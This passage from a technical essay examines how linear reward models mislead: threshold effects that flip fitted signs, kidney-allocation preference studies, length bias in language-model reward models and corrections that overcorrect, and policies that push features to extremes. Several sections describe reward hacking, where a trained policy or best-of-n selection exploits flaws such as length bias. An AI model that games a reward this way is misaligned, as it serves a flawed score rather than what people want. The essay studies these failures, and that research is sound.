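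This correction fails when v is zero. A model that replaces the gap with a yes/no feature for "at least one second" fits the original three drivers exactly, with weights of 1 and +0.5. We therefore can't tell from the data whether smooth braking is good or bad. Li (1997) studied this kind of ambiguity in *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression*. In one example, the outcome depends only on the logarithm of x₁, but x₂ is almost equal to that logarithm, so a straight line in x₂ also seems to fit well. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −1, the logarithmic model predicts −0.69 and the linear model predicts −1.

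Li measures the problem with κ. A straight line in one feature leaves some of the variation in the other unexplained, and κ is the share of that leftover variation that a curve could explain. For the drivers, κ is 1 / (1 + 18v) and the weight on smoothness is 0.5 − κ, so the weight has the wrong sign whenever κ is above 0.5. Li also shows that when κ is large, least squares can make the true relationship look straighter than it is, so plots of the errors may not reveal the curve.

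### Is it better to leave the feature out?

Including a second feature as a straight line can make the first feature's weight less accurate, even though a common reason to include it is to keep the two effects separate. In the original example, the correct weight for smoothness is +0.5. Leaving out the gap would have given +1, which is too large by 0.5, but including the gap as a straight line gives −0.5, which is off by 1 and has the wrong sign.

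Goff (2014), in *The Bias from Misspecification of Control Variables as Linear*, shows more generally that wrongly treating a control as linear can cause more bias than omitting it, though the bias can also vanish despite the nonlinearity. In the driving example, the linear control causes more bias than omission when v is below 1/9 and less when v is above 1/9. Goff also finds that, under an additional assumption, researchers can estimate an upper limit on the bias from their data. Bellemare (2015) discusses a related result by De Luca and colleagues, that adding variables to a regression may not reduce the bias if the longer regression is also misspecified.

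The political scientist Christopher Achen had made the practical case earlier, in *Let's Put Garbage-Can Regressions and Garbage-Can Probits Where They Belong* (2005). Achen argued against the belief that putting a long list of variables into a linear regression, logit or probit model controls for their effects, and warned that linear models are likely to be inaccurate without intensive study of the data. Achen's lecture slides, *Palpating the Cat*, give examples of effects that aren't linear. Election campaigns influence moderately informed people more than the well informed or the poorly informed, and wars are more common when the imbalance of power between two countries is moderate than when it is very large or very small. Achen advised readers to skip regressions that have many linear variables and no accompanying data analysis.

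Achen also proposed a "Rule of Three", under which a statistical model with more than three explanatory variables is meaningless. Blackwell (2013), in *The ART of Control*, called the rule "insanely misleading", since three variables are too few for most data. The driving example supports Achen's worry about straight lines, but not a fixed limit on the number of variables. Two features were enough to produce the wrong sign, and replacing the gap with the right yes/no feature would have removed the bias without reducing the number of features. Achen concedes in his slides that no mechanical rule fits every case.

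*Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and without Transparency* (Lenz and Sahn, 2020) reanalysed 64 articles from a leading political science journal. Adding the controls changed the sign of the main result in 6% of the articles, and in 2% of the articles the estimates were statistically significant both before and after the change. These figures suggest that reversals are uncommon in ordinary social science data. They don't measure how often a linear control causes a wrong sign, because the study didn't look for thresholds and nobody knows the true signs.

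Sometimes a linear control works well even though the true effect is curved. In a teaching simulation from *Bias remaining after adjusting for pre-treatment variables* (2024), the chance of receiving a treatment rises with x along a logistic curve, over a range where that curve is almost straight. The true treatment effect is 0.5. If the outcome also depended on x³ with a coefficient of 1, a linear control for x would shift the estimated effect by only about 0.002. Kunievsky's formula implies that the shift depends on the relationship between the features, which here is so nearly straight that Δ is tiny.

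### Logit models

A linear reward model fitted to comparisons is a logit model, because the probability of a choice is a logistic function of a weighted sum. In *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) examined what happens to logit models when the true relationship is nonlinear, treating the problem as one of missing features. A smooth curve in x can be written as a sum of x, x², x³ and so on, and a linear model leaves out every term after x. The missing terms are usually correlated with x and with the other features, so the fitted weights include some of their effects. In a linear regression, missing terms that are uncorrelated with the included features do not bias the weights. Signorino and Yilmaz point out that such terms can still bias the weights in a probit model, which is closely related to logit.

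The example is a game between two countries. The first decides whether to attack, and if it does, the second either resists or gives in. The first country's expected gain depends on what it would get from a surrender, what it would get from a war, and how likely the second country is to resist. That likelihood rises with a third feature, the second country's resolve, meaning its gain from resisting.

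Signorino and Yilmaz simulated 2,000 data sets, each with 2,000 decisions. They set all three true coefficients to 1 and drew the features evenly between −2 and 2. A model built on the structure of the game recovered all three coefficients on average. The ordinary logit model gave average weights of 0.49 for each of the attacker's two payoffs and 0.000 for resolve. A researcher using it would have concluded that the defender's resolve has no effect on the decision to attack. They also show mathematically that the weight on resolve can take the opposite sign to the true coefficient, depending on the attacker's average payoffs, and collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

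The chance of an attack is monotonic in each feature while the others are held fixed, which is why Signorino and Yilmaz call this an almost ideal case for logit. But the direction of a feature's effect can depend on the other features. More resolve discourages an attacker who would rather see the other side surrender than fight, and encourages one who would rather fight, so no single sign for resolve is right in both situations. The drivers are a cleaner example because a longer gap or smoother braking never reduces the true reward, whatever the value of the other feature.

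### When the sign is safe

Kunievsky's formula gives simple conditions under which a least-squares weight has the right sign. If the average value of T changes linearly with the other features, Δ is zero and the weight equals S. If more of T also never hurts, whatever the values of the other features, S can't be negative. This holds even if the other features' effects have thresholds, peaks or any other shape. *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects* (2021), by the economist Shoya Ishimaru, reaches a similar result, in which the weight is an average of true effects plus an error from the other features' omitted nonlinear effects.

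Independent features meet the condition because the average of T doesn't change with them. A single yes/no feature alongside T also meets it, since two points always lie on a line. With several yes/no features, the model may need a separate feature for every combination.

The condition has to hold for each feature separately. Among the original three drivers, smoothness takes only two values, so the average gap is a linear function of smoothness, and the sign of the gap's weight can't be reversed. Smoothness isn't a linear function of the gap, so the sign of its weight can be reversed.

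Jointly Gaussian features, meaning features that follow a multivariate normal distribution, also meet the condition, because the average of each one is always a linear function of the others. In that case the fitted weight has an even simpler meaning, which follows from Stein's lemma. Take one standard normal feature z with density φ, and a true reward g(z). Since φ′(z) = −zφ(z), integration by parts gives

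E[z·g(z)] = −∫ g(z)φ′(z) dz = ∫ g′(z)φ(z) dz = E[g′(z)]

For several Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, the same argument gives

Cov(x, r(x)) = Σ · E[∇r(x)]

where ∇r(x) is the list of the reward's slopes in each feature. Least squares finds its weights by multiplying the left-hand side by the inverse of Σ, so each weight equals the plain average of that feature's true slope over the data. For a step, the average slope is the height of the step times the density of the feature at the threshold. If gaps between cars were normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight on the gap would be about 0.48. The weight on smoothness would be exactly 0.5 however strongly the two features were correlated, as long as the correlation wasn't perfect.

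The sign is also safe for Bradley–Terry fits to Gaussian features. Suppose A and B are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, d is the difference in their features, and p is the true chance of preferring A. At the best weights, the average of p·d must equal the average of σ(w·d)·d. Applying Stein's lemma to both sides gives, for feature j,

wⱼ = E[∂p/∂Aⱼ − ∂p/∂Bⱼ] / (2·E[σ′(w·d)])

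The denominator is always positive. The numerator can't be negative if more of feature j in A never makes people less likely to choose A, and more of it in B never makes them more likely to choose A.

It is less clear how often real features come close to these conditions. Kunievsky considers an exactly linear relationship unlikely in general. Li is more optimistic about data with many features, because Peter Hall and Li proved that, under certain conditions, a closely related linearity requirement holds approximately for nearly every weighted sum of the features. Li still recommends checking this requirement for the weights a researcher has fitted.

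Changing a feature's scale can also break the condition or restore it. Kunievsky warns that if T is linearly related to the other features, log(T) generally won't be. In the driving example, replacing the gap with its square root gives the three drivers values of 0, 1 and 1.41. The fit is still exact, but the weight on smooth braking changes from −0.5 to +0.09.

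## Where have threshold effects been measured, and what did linear fits miss?

Researchers have measured threshold effects in how people decide who should receive a kidney and in how language reward models score answers of different lengths. In the kidney decisions, a linear model predicted people's choices almost as well as a model with thresholds, but it misdescribed how they chose. Many corrections for length bias subtract a fixed amount from the score for every word, which can replace a bias towards long answers with a bias against them. Neither case includes a fitted weight known to have the wrong sign.

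### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. Each description gave the patient's expected years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity level, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

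Three participants treated the number of dependents as "none or any". One of them, P18, would not weigh one child losing a parent against two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". For P18, the value of dependents rises between zero and one and stays flat after that.

Four participants, again including P18, cared about waiting time only when it was between five and ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so this threshold may partly come from the briefing. Two participants suggested lowering a patient's priority for age only if the patient was much older than the rest. In all, 10 of the 20 participants used a threshold or treated a feature nonlinearly in some other way.

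Seven participants also ignored small differences between the patients. P18, for example, ignored a two-year difference in waiting time. No reward function, even a nonlinear one, can represent this habit exactly. If it scores 1 and 3 years on the list equally, and 3 and 5 years equally, it must also score 1 and 5 years equally. But someone who ignores two-year gaps may well care about a four-year gap.

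The interviewers then described five ways of deciding and asked how well each matched the participant's own. Many participants chose the one that gives each feature a priority weight and adds up the weights, although they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. So people can sincerely say they add up weights even when they apply thresholds to the features first. The 20 interviews show that such thresholds exist, but they are too few to estimate how common thresholds are in the population.

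### Predicting the choices with and without thresholds

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected a much larger set of kidney choices, with 60 pairs of patients per session and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) used these data to compare several kinds of model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They had about 383 answers from each of 15 people in the first study and about 330 from each of 40 people in the second.

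Their model is additive: it learns a separate curve for each feature and sums the results. Each curve must either always rise or always fall. For the real participants, the curves could also change with one other feature. The linear alternative was logistic regression on the differences between the two patients' features, which is the Bradley–Terry fit with a linear reward.

Cousins and colleagues fitted each model separately to each person, using 70% of that person's answers, and tested it on the remaining 30%. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed known rules, several of them with thresholds taken from the interviews, and generated 1,000 choices from each. The table gives the average held-out accuracy, the share of test answers that a model predicted correctly.

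| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, adding thresholds improved accuracy by at most one percentage point, while accuracy typically varied by five or six points from person to person. The other flexible models did worse than the linear model on real people, probably because a few hundred answers is little data for fitting curves. The linear model did clearly worse only on the simulated decision-makers.

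There was also little room for improvement on the real data, because people didn't always answer the same comparison the same way. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of the comparisons throughout the second study. On the three controversial ones, people gave their own usual answer only 86 to 88% of the time, so a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would have been right only that often. On the three uncontroversial ones, it would have been right about 99% of the time.

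### A simulated decision-maker with known thresholds

The simulated decision-maker DM1 shows most clearly what a linear fit misses, because its rule is known. DM1 gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one point to each patient with any dependents, and one point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in points, and chooses the patient favored by the result.

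Cousins and colleagues' model predicted 76% of DM1's choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree. Their model's fitted curves for dependents and waiting time jumped in about the right places. The logistic regression had only one weight per feature, so nobody could tell from it that a second dependent, or eight years of waiting rather than seven, made no difference to DM1.

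The accuracies are close partly because of the noise. When the patients are one point apart, even someone who knew the rule exactly would predict only 84% of the choices, and when they are tied, only 50%. Suppose half of all patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years, the two are independent, and the years of life gained are never tied. Knowing the whole rule would then give an accuracy of about 80%:

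7/16 × 0.841 + 4/16 × 0.5 + 4/16 × 0.977 + 1/16 × 0.999 ≈ 0.80

The four terms cover patients who are one, zero, two and three points apart. With a ceiling near 80%, two models can score within two percentage points of each other and still differ greatly in how well they describe the rule.

DM1's rule for years of life gives one point to the patient who gains more, whether the difference is one year or twenty. No reward function can also match this rule exactly, because it would have to give 30 years one point more than 20, 20 years one point more than 10, and 30 years only one point more than 10. Cousins and colleagues' model can therefore only approximate it.

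The other four simulated decision-makers follow different rules. DM2 first looks for a patient with dependents. If that doesn't decide the choice, it considers years of life, then waiting time. DM3 adds up points, with diminishing returns for years of life and a threshold at five years of waiting. DM4 also uses diminishing returns for years of life, but considers the features in order of priority. DM5 has no thresholds and counts how many features favour each patient. It was the only one of the five on which Cousins and colleagues' model did not beat both logistic regression and the neural network.

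### A real participant

Cousins and colleagues describe one real participant in detail, P4 from the first study, who is a different person from P4 in the interviews. Their model correctly predicted 78% of this person's held-out choices, with a spread of 5 points over repeated splits of the data. Logistic regression predicted 76%, with a spread of 4 points, and a decision tree predicted 70%.

All the fitted models treated the number of dependents and the number of alcoholic drinks per day as the most important features. Logistic regression also gave past crimes little weight, in agreement with Cousins and colleagues' model. But it missed three further patterns:

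- Having one dependent instead of none made a large difference, and having two instead of one made little.
- Years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents.
- Years of life and alcoholic drinks had thresholds of their own, depending on the number of dependents.

The decision tree was less accurate than the other simpler model, but it described P4 better because it found the first two of these patterns. However, nobody knows P4's true rule. The description comes from the model that fitted slightly better, by two points, which is less than the spread. The evidence for these particular thresholds is therefore weaker than it is for DM1.

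### Why a straight line predicts so well here

In the first study, each feature took only three values. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependents, so 0, 1 and 2 dependents are worth 0, 1 and 1 points. The least-squares line has a slope of one half, so it undervalues the first dependent by half a point and overvalues the second by the same amount. It still ranks 0 dependents below both 1 and 2.

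The line gives a false preference only between 1 and 2 dependents, a combination that occurs in two ninths of random pairs. In those pairs, it changes the predicted choice only if the other features favour the patient with one dependent by less than half a point. The predicted choice can also be wrong between 0 and 1 dependents, if the other features favour the patient without dependents by between half a point and one point. In all other pairs, the errors in the weights don't change the predicted choice.

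The errors grow if a system applies the same weights to patients unlike those in the study. This person would give a patient one point for having either one dependent or five, but the linear fit gives a patient with five dependents 2.5 points. That score could outweigh a difference in medical benefit that the person considers much more important.

### Why these data were unlikely to produce wrong signs

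Cousins and colleagues report missed thresholds but no reversed signs, largely because of the survey's design. Boerstler and colleagues drew most patients' features at random from lists of possible values, and Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated comparisons, which were not random. The features in the remaining data were therefore independent of each other.

When features are independent, a Bradley–Terry fit won't give a feature the wrong sign, for much the same reason that least squares won't. If two patients swap their values of one feature and everything else stays the same, the new pair is as likely to occur as the old one. If more of the feature never hurts, patient A's chance of winning is at least as high in the version where A has the larger value. The average of p·dⱼ therefore can't be negative, where p is the true chance that A wins and dⱼ is A's value of feature j minus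 the other patient's.

At the best weights, this average equals the average of σ(w·d)·dⱼ, as in the Gaussian case. By the same swapping argument, the second average has the same sign as the weight wⱼ. So a feature that never makes an answer worse can't get a negative weight, however many thresholds there are and even if its importance depends on the other features, as it did for P4. With only a few hundred answers, though, a weak feature could still get the wrong sign by chance.

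Real waiting lists don't have this protection, because a patient's age, number of dependents and expected years of life gained are related. A linear model fitted to actual decisions about kidneys could therefore offset an error in one weight with an error in another, as in the example of the three drivers.

The argument also requires monotonic effects, and obesity may be an exception. Boerstler and colleagues' scale ran from underweight through normal weight to very morbidly obese. If someone favours patients of normal weight, their preference peaks partway along this scale, and a single linear coefficient must be wrong on one side of the peak. Cousins and colleagues' model could not have found such a peak either, because they assumed that every feature in their data was monotonic and constrained their curves to match.

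### Heart transplants

Linear models have recently done well in another transplant study. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare the overall results of allocation systems instead of individual patients. The results included the average years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged groups. After about 40 questions per person, the fitted linear rewards predicted 76% of the answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding cases people called too close to decide.

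Thirteen of the participants had also explained their answers in writing. For these 13, the linear model was right 82.3% of the time, and the best of several methods that gave the explanations to a large language model was right 79.2% of the time. Zilberstein and colleagues take this as support for linear rewards in their setting, but the gap is about four answers out of 130 (ten questions for each of 13 people). They also compared the linear rewards only with language models, not with a model that fits a curve to each feature, so the result gives little evidence about thresholds.

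The linear model in this study could not learn a wrong sign, because Zilberstein and colleagues oriented every feature so that larger values were better and allowed only nonnegative weights. If people wanted more of a feature only up to a point, the model could only understate or overstate its value.

They also give a theoretical reason for choosing linear rewards. Suppose two people have arbitrary monotonic preferences, and a system must find the outcome best for them jointly. In the worst case, the information it needs from them grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a good argument against trying to learn arbitrary monotonic preferences, but a weaker one against adding one threshold per feature, which requires only a few extra numbers.

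### How reward varies with the length of an answer

The other well-measured case is length bias in reward models for language models. These reward models are usually large neural networks that score an answer to a question. They have no explicit weight on length, but they often give long answers higher scores than they deserve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as the most common kind of stylistic shortcut. Many corrections for the bias assume that it is linear, growing by the same amount with every extra word.

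Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the shape of the relationship between an answer's length and its reward score. They trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic data set. They then trained a small network, which could learn a curve of almost any shape, to predict that model's score from length alone. The training maximized the correlation between the network's predictions and the scores.

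The curve rose in a nearly straight line up to about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). After that it flattened considerably and in some cases fell slightly. Where it bends presumably depends on the data, and the answers in this data set were fairly short.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model further to predict human choices, penalising any correlation between its scores and the fitted curve. They alternated between training the two networks so that the curve could follow changes in the bias. They compared the result with an uncorrected model and two corrections that assume a straight line. One subtracts a constant times the length from the score. The other, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and uses linear correlation to keep them apart.

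The table shows their results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The first two columns of numbers give the share of held-out human judgements that each reward model predicted correctly, with one column for cases where people chose the longer answer and one for cases where they chose the shorter. The last two columns show how GPT-4 judged answers produced using the reward model against those of the starting model, with a statistical adjustment for length. In one column, the reward model picked the best of eight answers, and in the other it labelled pairs of answers for training a language model.

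| Correction | Correct when people chose the longer answer | Correct when people chose the shorter answer | Win rate, best of eight | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| Constant penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% |

The straight-line corrections removed only a small part of the imbalance between the first two columns, whereas the fitted curve reduced it from 24 points to 8. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% with no correction to 69.8% with the curve. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, so a reward model can get many judgements right by relying on length. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the problem, much as it was with the kidney data.

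Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma2-9B, another open model. The fitted curve had a win rate of 66.7% for the best of eight answers, compared with 63.5% for ODIN and 62.7% for the constant penalty. The constant penalty did slightly worse than no correction. These results favour the curve but don't isolate the effect of its shape, because the methods also train the reward model differently.

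### How a constant penalty overcorrects

Suppose readers don't care about length, but a reward model adds 0.01 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing for the rest. The bias is then 1 point for every answer of 100 tokens or more. A developer who looks only at answers under 100 tokens will measure a slope of 0.01 and subtract 0.01 points per token from every score. This removes the bias for those answers, but an answer of 300 tokens now scores 2 points less than it should.

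A developer who fits a line to answers of all lengths does better, but still creates a bias against longer answers over part of the range. If the lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 300 tokens, Yitzhaki's weights give the steep stretch 7/27 of the total weight, so the fitted slope is about 0.0026 points per token. Subtracting it leaves these errors:

| Length in tokens | Original bias | After subtracting 0.01 per token | After subtracting 0.0026 per token |
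|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1 | −1 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 1 | −2 | 0.22 |

In the last column, the score still favours longer answers up to 100 tokens, but favours shorter ones above that. The correlation between the remaining bias and length is exactly zero, so a developer who tests for a linear relationship will find nothing wrong. Any constant penalty makes the score favour shorter answers where the original curve is flat, and if the curve already falls for long answers, the penalty makes it fall more steeply.

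*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this point. It measures a reward's dependence on length by the weight on length in the best linear fit. If a developer estimates this weight on a test set and subtracts its contribution, the new weight is zero on that test set by construction. But the best linear fit depends on the data, so the weight can become nonzero again on the answers a language model produces after training on the corrected reward.

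They also tested a constant penalty by training a small language model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its results on a multiple-choice test did not change. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. The experiment doesn't show whether a curved penalty would have prevented these problems, since shorter answers may cause them whatever the shape of the penalty.

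### Bias towards length and what readers want

We can't tell from a curve of reward against length how much of the effect is a mistake. Suppose readers want enough detail to understand an answer and don't care about length after that. Their true preferences would rise with length and then level off, like the curve Zhao and colleagues found, and removing the curve would remove something readers value. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed answers, and that the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

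To separate the two, researchers need to change the length while keeping the relevant quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer (about 171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (about 184) and a verbose version of the correct answer (about 477). A reward model without length bias should score the verbose correct answer above the incorrect one as often as it does the concise correct answer.

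All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. A 2023 model based on the DeBERTa network chose the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models did the opposite, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. The developers of these newer models had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

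Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, penalised verbosity in the mathematics test, but its scores on a broad set of questions and answers had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length. Longer answers in that set may have been better on average, or the model may treat length differently in other subjects. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might add a length penalty and so worsen the bias against verbose mathematics answers.

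Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model in their length-penalty experiment, so on some questions they may have added a length penalty to a reward that already penalised length.

### How much length bias remains in 2026

Length bias persists in 2026, but its size and direction depend on the reward model and the test. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday questions and scored them with the five reward models. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the models. On mathematics problems it averaged 0.08. These correlations are small, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of many answers can still exploit them.

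Linear methods can still reduce this bias. Fein and colleagues reduced the two averages to 0.04 and 0.01 by removing a single direction from the reward models' internal representations. Their correction can follow a curved relationship between length and reward because it is linear in those representations, not in the number of words.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a strong length bias in process reward models too, which score the individual steps of an argument rather than the whole answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models often use more words than necessary, even when users ask them to be concise. It also reviews a finding that GPT-4, as a judge, preferred long answers even when they were wrong. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this may not hold for current judges.

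### The missing example of a reversed weight

No published study appears to have shown that a threshold gave a feature the wrong sign in a linear reward model fitted to real human judgements. The closest documented reversal is the bias against verbose answers in newer reward models, but those models are neural networks, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of training data, not to a threshold. The pandemic rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted to raw observations aren't examples either, because their negative scores describe whole rankings, not single weights.

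The lack of examples is weak evidence that reversals are rare, because few studies could have detected one. To detect one, a researcher has to know the true direction of the feature's effect, fit a linear model without restricting the signs of its weights, and use data in which the features are related or the effect has a peak. The kidney survey made its features independent, and the heart study ruled out negative weights in advance.

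A direct test would be easy with simulated decision-makers such as DM1, because their true rules are known. Researchers could generate patients whose features are correlated as they are on a real waiting list, fit a logistic regression to DM1's choices, and count how often a weight has the wrong sign.

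## What does a policy trained on a linear reward do?

A policy trained on a linear reward pushes each feature as far as it can. If people want a middle value, the policy misses it whether the weight is positive or negative. Developers usually restrain the policy by penalising it for departing from its earlier behaviour. With this penalty, the first small change raises the true reward under fairly general conditions, and the harm comes later, as training goes further.

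### Why the highest score is at an edge

With a linear reward, no dose between the allowed minimum and maximum can be the unique best choice. The reward for any such dose is the average of the rewards for two other doses, one slightly higher and one lower by the same amount, so at least one of those doses must do as well or better. If several features can each vary freely over their own range, the highest reward is at a corner, with every feature at its maximum or minimum.

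In the drug example with doses from 0 to 10, a policy trained with the weight of +0.013 learned from comparisons chooses 10 units, which has a value of −20. A policy trained with the weight of −1.79 fitted to scores chooses no drug, which has a value of 0. The best dose is 8 units, which has a value of 8.

Holding the average dose at 8 units would not solve the problem. A policy that gives 10 units to four out of every five patients and nothing to the fifth gets the same linear score as one that gives everyone 8 units, but its true reward averages −16 instead of 8.

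The reward model learned weights of 1 on the gap and −0.5 on smooth braking from the three drivers. If the gap can be anything from 0 to 2 seconds and smoothness anything from 0 to 1, the policy keeps a two-second gap and brakes in the ordinary way. This earns a true reward of 1, but braking smoothly at the same gap would earn 1.5. If both weights were positive, whatever their size, the policy would keep the same gap and brake smoothly. So when every effect is monotonic and the features can vary independently, the best value of each feature is at one end of its range, and the model only has to get the signs of the weights right.

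### The mini-golf experiment

A 2020 mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues was an early demonstration with human participants. A linear reward whose only features are speed and angle can favour fast or slow shots and left or right ones, but not a moderate speed or angle. The highest-scoring shots land near the corners of the area the robot can reach, so a shot to a target in the middle never scores highest.

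Each of the 10 users privately gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, then answered 50 comparisons. Fifteen trained a linear model that selected its own questions, 15 trained the more flexible Gaussian process, which also selected its own, and 15 trained a Gaussian process with random questions. The last five tested all three models. The robot then played the shot each model scored highest, and users rated each shot from 1 to 9.

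| Model | Accuracy on test questions | User rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |

The accuracies come from only 50 test answers in total, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.74 is six answers. The ratings are more informative. The first two models predicted choices equally well, but users rated the linear model's shot 1.7 points lower. This gap is uncertain with so few users, but we would expect it from the edge result, because maximising a model's score tests it on the most extreme shots, while predicting choices tests it on ordinary ones. The linear model occasionally got high ratings, when a user's favourite target was near the edge.

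Using the linear model to select questions also worked badly, because it repeatedly produced questions about shots at the boundary, some of which missed the target area altogether. These questions may explain part of the model's poor result. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the study again and adds experiments in which people also place outcomes in ordered categories. Other work has since extended the edge problem to features that a robot can't set independently.

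### When features trade off against each other

A robot that keeps further away from obstacles usually has to travel further. The sizes of the weights then matter too, and a linear reward can miss a good compromise even if both effects are monotonic. Suppose a robot can choose among three paths, and lower costs are better:

| Path | Cost of length | Cost of closeness to obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 9 |
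| Intermediate | 6 | 6 |
| Wide detour | 9 | 1 |

The two extreme paths average 5 on each cost, less than the intermediate path's 6. For any positive weights, at least one extreme path therefore has a lower weighted total than the intermediate path. But someone who cares most about the worse of the two costs would prefer the intermediate path, whose worse cost is 6 rather than 9.

*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that this happens in simple planning problems, such as finding a way around two obstacles. A weighted sum recovered only a small subset of the worthwhile trade-offs between path length and distance from the obstacles, and no choice of weights could recover the rest. Scoring each path by its largest weighted cost can recover all of them with the same number of weights, but it makes finding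 the best path on a map of connected points computationally hard.

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem in robots trained by deep reinforcement learning. It uses a formula that can be adjusted between the largest cost and the weighted sum. Using the largest cost makes the missing compromises reachable, but training runs more smoothly when the formula is closer to the weighted sum, where it approximates the largest cost less well.

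### A linear penalty inside a curved reward

A policy trained on a reward with a linear term can settle between the extremes of that feature if another part of the reward curves. For example, developers often train language models with a reward for correct answers minus a fixed penalty per token. Under the penalty alone, an empty answer would score highest. But if the chance of a correct answer rises with length and then flattens, the expected total is highest at the length where the expected reward gained from one more token equals the penalty for it.

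Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at a middle length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best penalised version of one 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. That penalty was linear in length and penalised each token more heavily on problems the model usually solved. The researchers had to find the right strength by trial, and a smaller model did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

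The peak occurred because, as answers got longer, the model's most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but its individual answers varied more.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common length penalty in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 minus γ times its length in tokens. The coefficient γ has to be small, because even at γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens scores below a wrong one. The paper reports that naively adding such penalties often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question.

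### Keeping the policy near its starting point

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually add something else that curves: a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, meaning the policy before reward training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If r̂ is the fitted reward, training looks for the policy π that maximises

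E[r̂(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the exact solution is

π_λ(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(λ·r̂(x))

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula. It multiplies each outcome's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As λ grows, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes, and with a linear reward it ends up at the same edge as before.

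To see what happens on the way, write r for the true reward. Its average under the new policy is the sum of π_ref(x)·r(x)·exp(λr̂(x)) divided by the sum of π_ref(x)·exp(λr̂(x)). Differentiating this ratio gives

d/dλ E_λ[r] = E_λ[r·r̂] − E_λ[r]·E_λ[r̂] = Cov_λ(r, r̂)

where the subscript λ means an average over the current policy's outcomes. So more optimisation helps as long as the fitted and true rewards still move together among the outcomes the policy now produces.

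Suppose researchers fitted r̂ by least squares to the reference policy's own outcomes. The errors r − r̂ are then uncorrelated with every feature, and so with r̂, which is a weighted sum of the features. At λ = 0 this leaves

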